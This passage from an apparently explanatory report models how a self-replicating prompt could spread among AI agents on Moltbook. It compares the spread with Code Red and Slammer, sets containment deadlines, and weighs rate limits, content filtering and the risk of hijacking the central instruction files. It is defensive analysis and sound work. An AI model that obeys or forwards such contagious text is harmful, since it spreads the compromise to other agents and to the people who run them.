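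Usage limits cap how often an agent can send a text. On 31 January, Moltbook limited each agent to 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart. An infected agent could use its whole daily allowance in 33 minutes. If *p* was 0.05, the agent would infect five others a day if each comment reached one new reader, and 500 if each reached a hundred. Limiting messages therefore does little to slow a text where each message has many readers.

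Zerhoudi and colleagues saw no effect of the comment limit in the site's overall data. The agent eudaemon_0 averaged 566 comments a day, although it may have made many of them before the limit began. Other limits did stop agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that Moltbook accepted about 100 requests a minute through its API, and the researchers who ran agents every 20 minutes had to restart some sessions by hand after they hit rate limits.

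In 2002, Williamson, of HP Laboratories, proposed an early automatic defense against worms that limited how quickly each computer could contact machines new to it. The limit would barely affect most ordinary use, but it would slow a scanning worm, which contacts new machines constantly. It also works before anyone has identified the worm. According to Moore and colleagues, it could slow a worm up to tenfold if every computer used it, but growth would still be exponential. A tenfold slowdown would lengthen Code Red's doubling time from 23 minutes to almost four hours, and Slammer's from 10 seconds to 99 seconds.

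A similar limit could restrict how many new contacts an agent messages per hour. It would suit private messages better than public posts, which aren't addressed to anyone in particular. Moltbook's closest equivalent, introduced on 8 February, caps new accounts at three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues credit this cap with reducing first-day activity by 88%, from about 33 actions per agent to four. The cap can't explain the whole drop, because comments fell from about 29 per agent to fewer than one, far below the 20 allowed. The agents that joined later probably behaved differently anyway.

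### How fast containment had to be in 2003

*Internet Quarantine* simulated how quickly defenders would have to react to a worm and how much of the internet they would have to cover. The simulated worm resembled Code Red. It could infect 360,000 machines, and each infected machine sent ten random probes per second. These figures give a *K* of about 3 per hour, so it spread faster than the real Code Red. Every probe that found a vulnerable machine infected it immediately.

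The researchers first assumed an ideal defence in which every machine took part and learned of an infection after the same delay. They counted the defence as fully effective if it held the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines for 24 hours in 95% of runs.

One method was to block each infected machine by its address. This worked only if the defence reacted in under 20 minutes, because at 3 new victims per hour, an infected machine takes an average of 20 minutes to infect another. If defenders always block it sooner, its reproduction number *R* is below the epidemic threshold of 1.

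The other method was to recognise the worm's content and block every copy at once. Defenders then had up to two hours, because a single alert stopped all further infections and they only had to recognise the worm before it had spread widely.

Faster worms left defenders much less time. To limit infections to 10% for a worm making 100 probes per second, defenders had to react within 3 minutes if they blocked addresses, or 18 minutes if they blocked content. The study later gives the same 18 minutes for a limit of 1%, which seems to be a mistake, since a stricter limit requires a faster reaction. Scaling the 18 minutes by *K* gives about two minutes for Slammer, but many sites took an hour or so to install filters.

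The ideal defence also covered every route between machines. In a simulation that used a map of the real internet and a two-hour reaction time, filters at the edges of 75% of customer networks let the worm infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest providers kept infections below 5%, because most traffic between other networks passes through those providers.

Even the 100 largest providers together could not keep the faster worm below 18%, however quickly they reacted. Moore and colleagues attribute this to the 0.3% of routes that remained open, but that figure counts routes between networks. Their table shows that 1.1% of routes between individual machines remained open. At 100 probes per second, *K* is about 30 per hour, and 1.1% of that is 0.33 per hour. If the open routes were evenly spread, the worm would still double about every two hours and grow almost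 3,000-fold in a day.

### The same deadlines for agents

The same reasoning gives rough deadlines for defending the agents in the illustration. Isolating infected agents one by one works if defenders take less than 1/*K* on average to isolate each one. To block the text everywhere, defenders have to act before it spreads to 1% of the 10,000 agents, the limit assumed here.

| Agents check every | Isolate each infected agent within | Block the text everywhere within |
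|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 hours | 37 hours |
| 30 minutes | 1 hour | 4.6 hours |
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 9 minutes |

People could plausibly meet the deadlines in the first row. They could also plausibly meet the second-row deadline for blocking the text, if somebody noticed it early. Only an automatic system could reliably meet the deadlines in the last row. The second column of deadlines is for an average outbreak, and one that happened to spread faster than average at first would leave less time.

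The longer deadlines apply only if one filter recognises every copy. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm changed with each copy, defenders could need a separate signature for each infected machine, and blocking content would then be no better than blocking addresses. If models reword a text as they pass it on, the same could happen, and defenders would face the shorter deadlines.

### Who could see the text and stop it

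Slammer was easy to filter because it used a port that few organisations needed, but a self-replicating prompt travels in the same messages as agents' ordinary work. For example, 48% of the links that Zerhoudi and colleagues found on Moltbook, nearly half a million, led to ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for add-ons. A contagious text recommending a malicious add-on would be hard to pick out among them.

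Defenders of agents have an advantage that defenders of the internet lacked in 2003. Model companies receive the text that their customers' agents read and can filter out a known worm. A platform such as Moltbook stores every post and can delete posts or suspend accounts. Moltbook briefly suspended the agent eudaemon_0 after it failed a test designed to detect humans posing as agents.

Platforms can also delay posts before anyone reads them. From 25 February, Moltbook held back new posts until the agent that wrote them had solved a math puzzle, and the share of posts still waiting rose from 29% to 67%. Spam still nearly doubled as a share of posts in the following week. But a similar delay during an outbreak would lengthen *t* for every agent on the site, without anyone having to identify the contagious text first.

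Moltbook can also change what agents do by editing the instruction file they fetch at every check-in. Around 1 March, it began instructing agents not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%, though the data cover only four days after the change.

Other instructions had less effect. After Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion in its main forum, cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% within a week. But their share of the forum's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that the forum's total posts fell by about 80%, so the ban explains little of the initial drop in cryptocurrency posts.

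Central control of the instructions is also a risk. ClawHub warns people installing the Moltbook add-on that whoever runs the service could change agents' behaviour by editing the instruction files. An attacker who gained control of those files could, within 30 minutes, reach every agent that follows them, without any agent passing a text to another. That would be far faster than the illustration's contagion among agents on a 30-minute timer.

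Model companies and messaging platforms can't see every text that agents exchange. When an owner runs both the agent software and the model on their own machine, no model company receives the text. Some of the messaging platforms that OpenClaw works with encrypt private messages, so the platform can't read them. If a text moved between services, each company would see only part of its spread, and companies would have to share warnings quickly, much as internet providers would have had to in 2003.

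Incomplete coverage could still slow an outbreak a great deal. Suppose model companies block a text for 90% of the agents in the illustration, and the unprotected 10% are spread evenly among them. For agents on a 30-minute timer, the doubling time rises from 42 minutes to about seven hours. The outbreak dies out if the owners of unprotected agents remove the text within ten hours on average. As with a mix of models, the protection is much weaker if the unprotected agents mostly write to one another.
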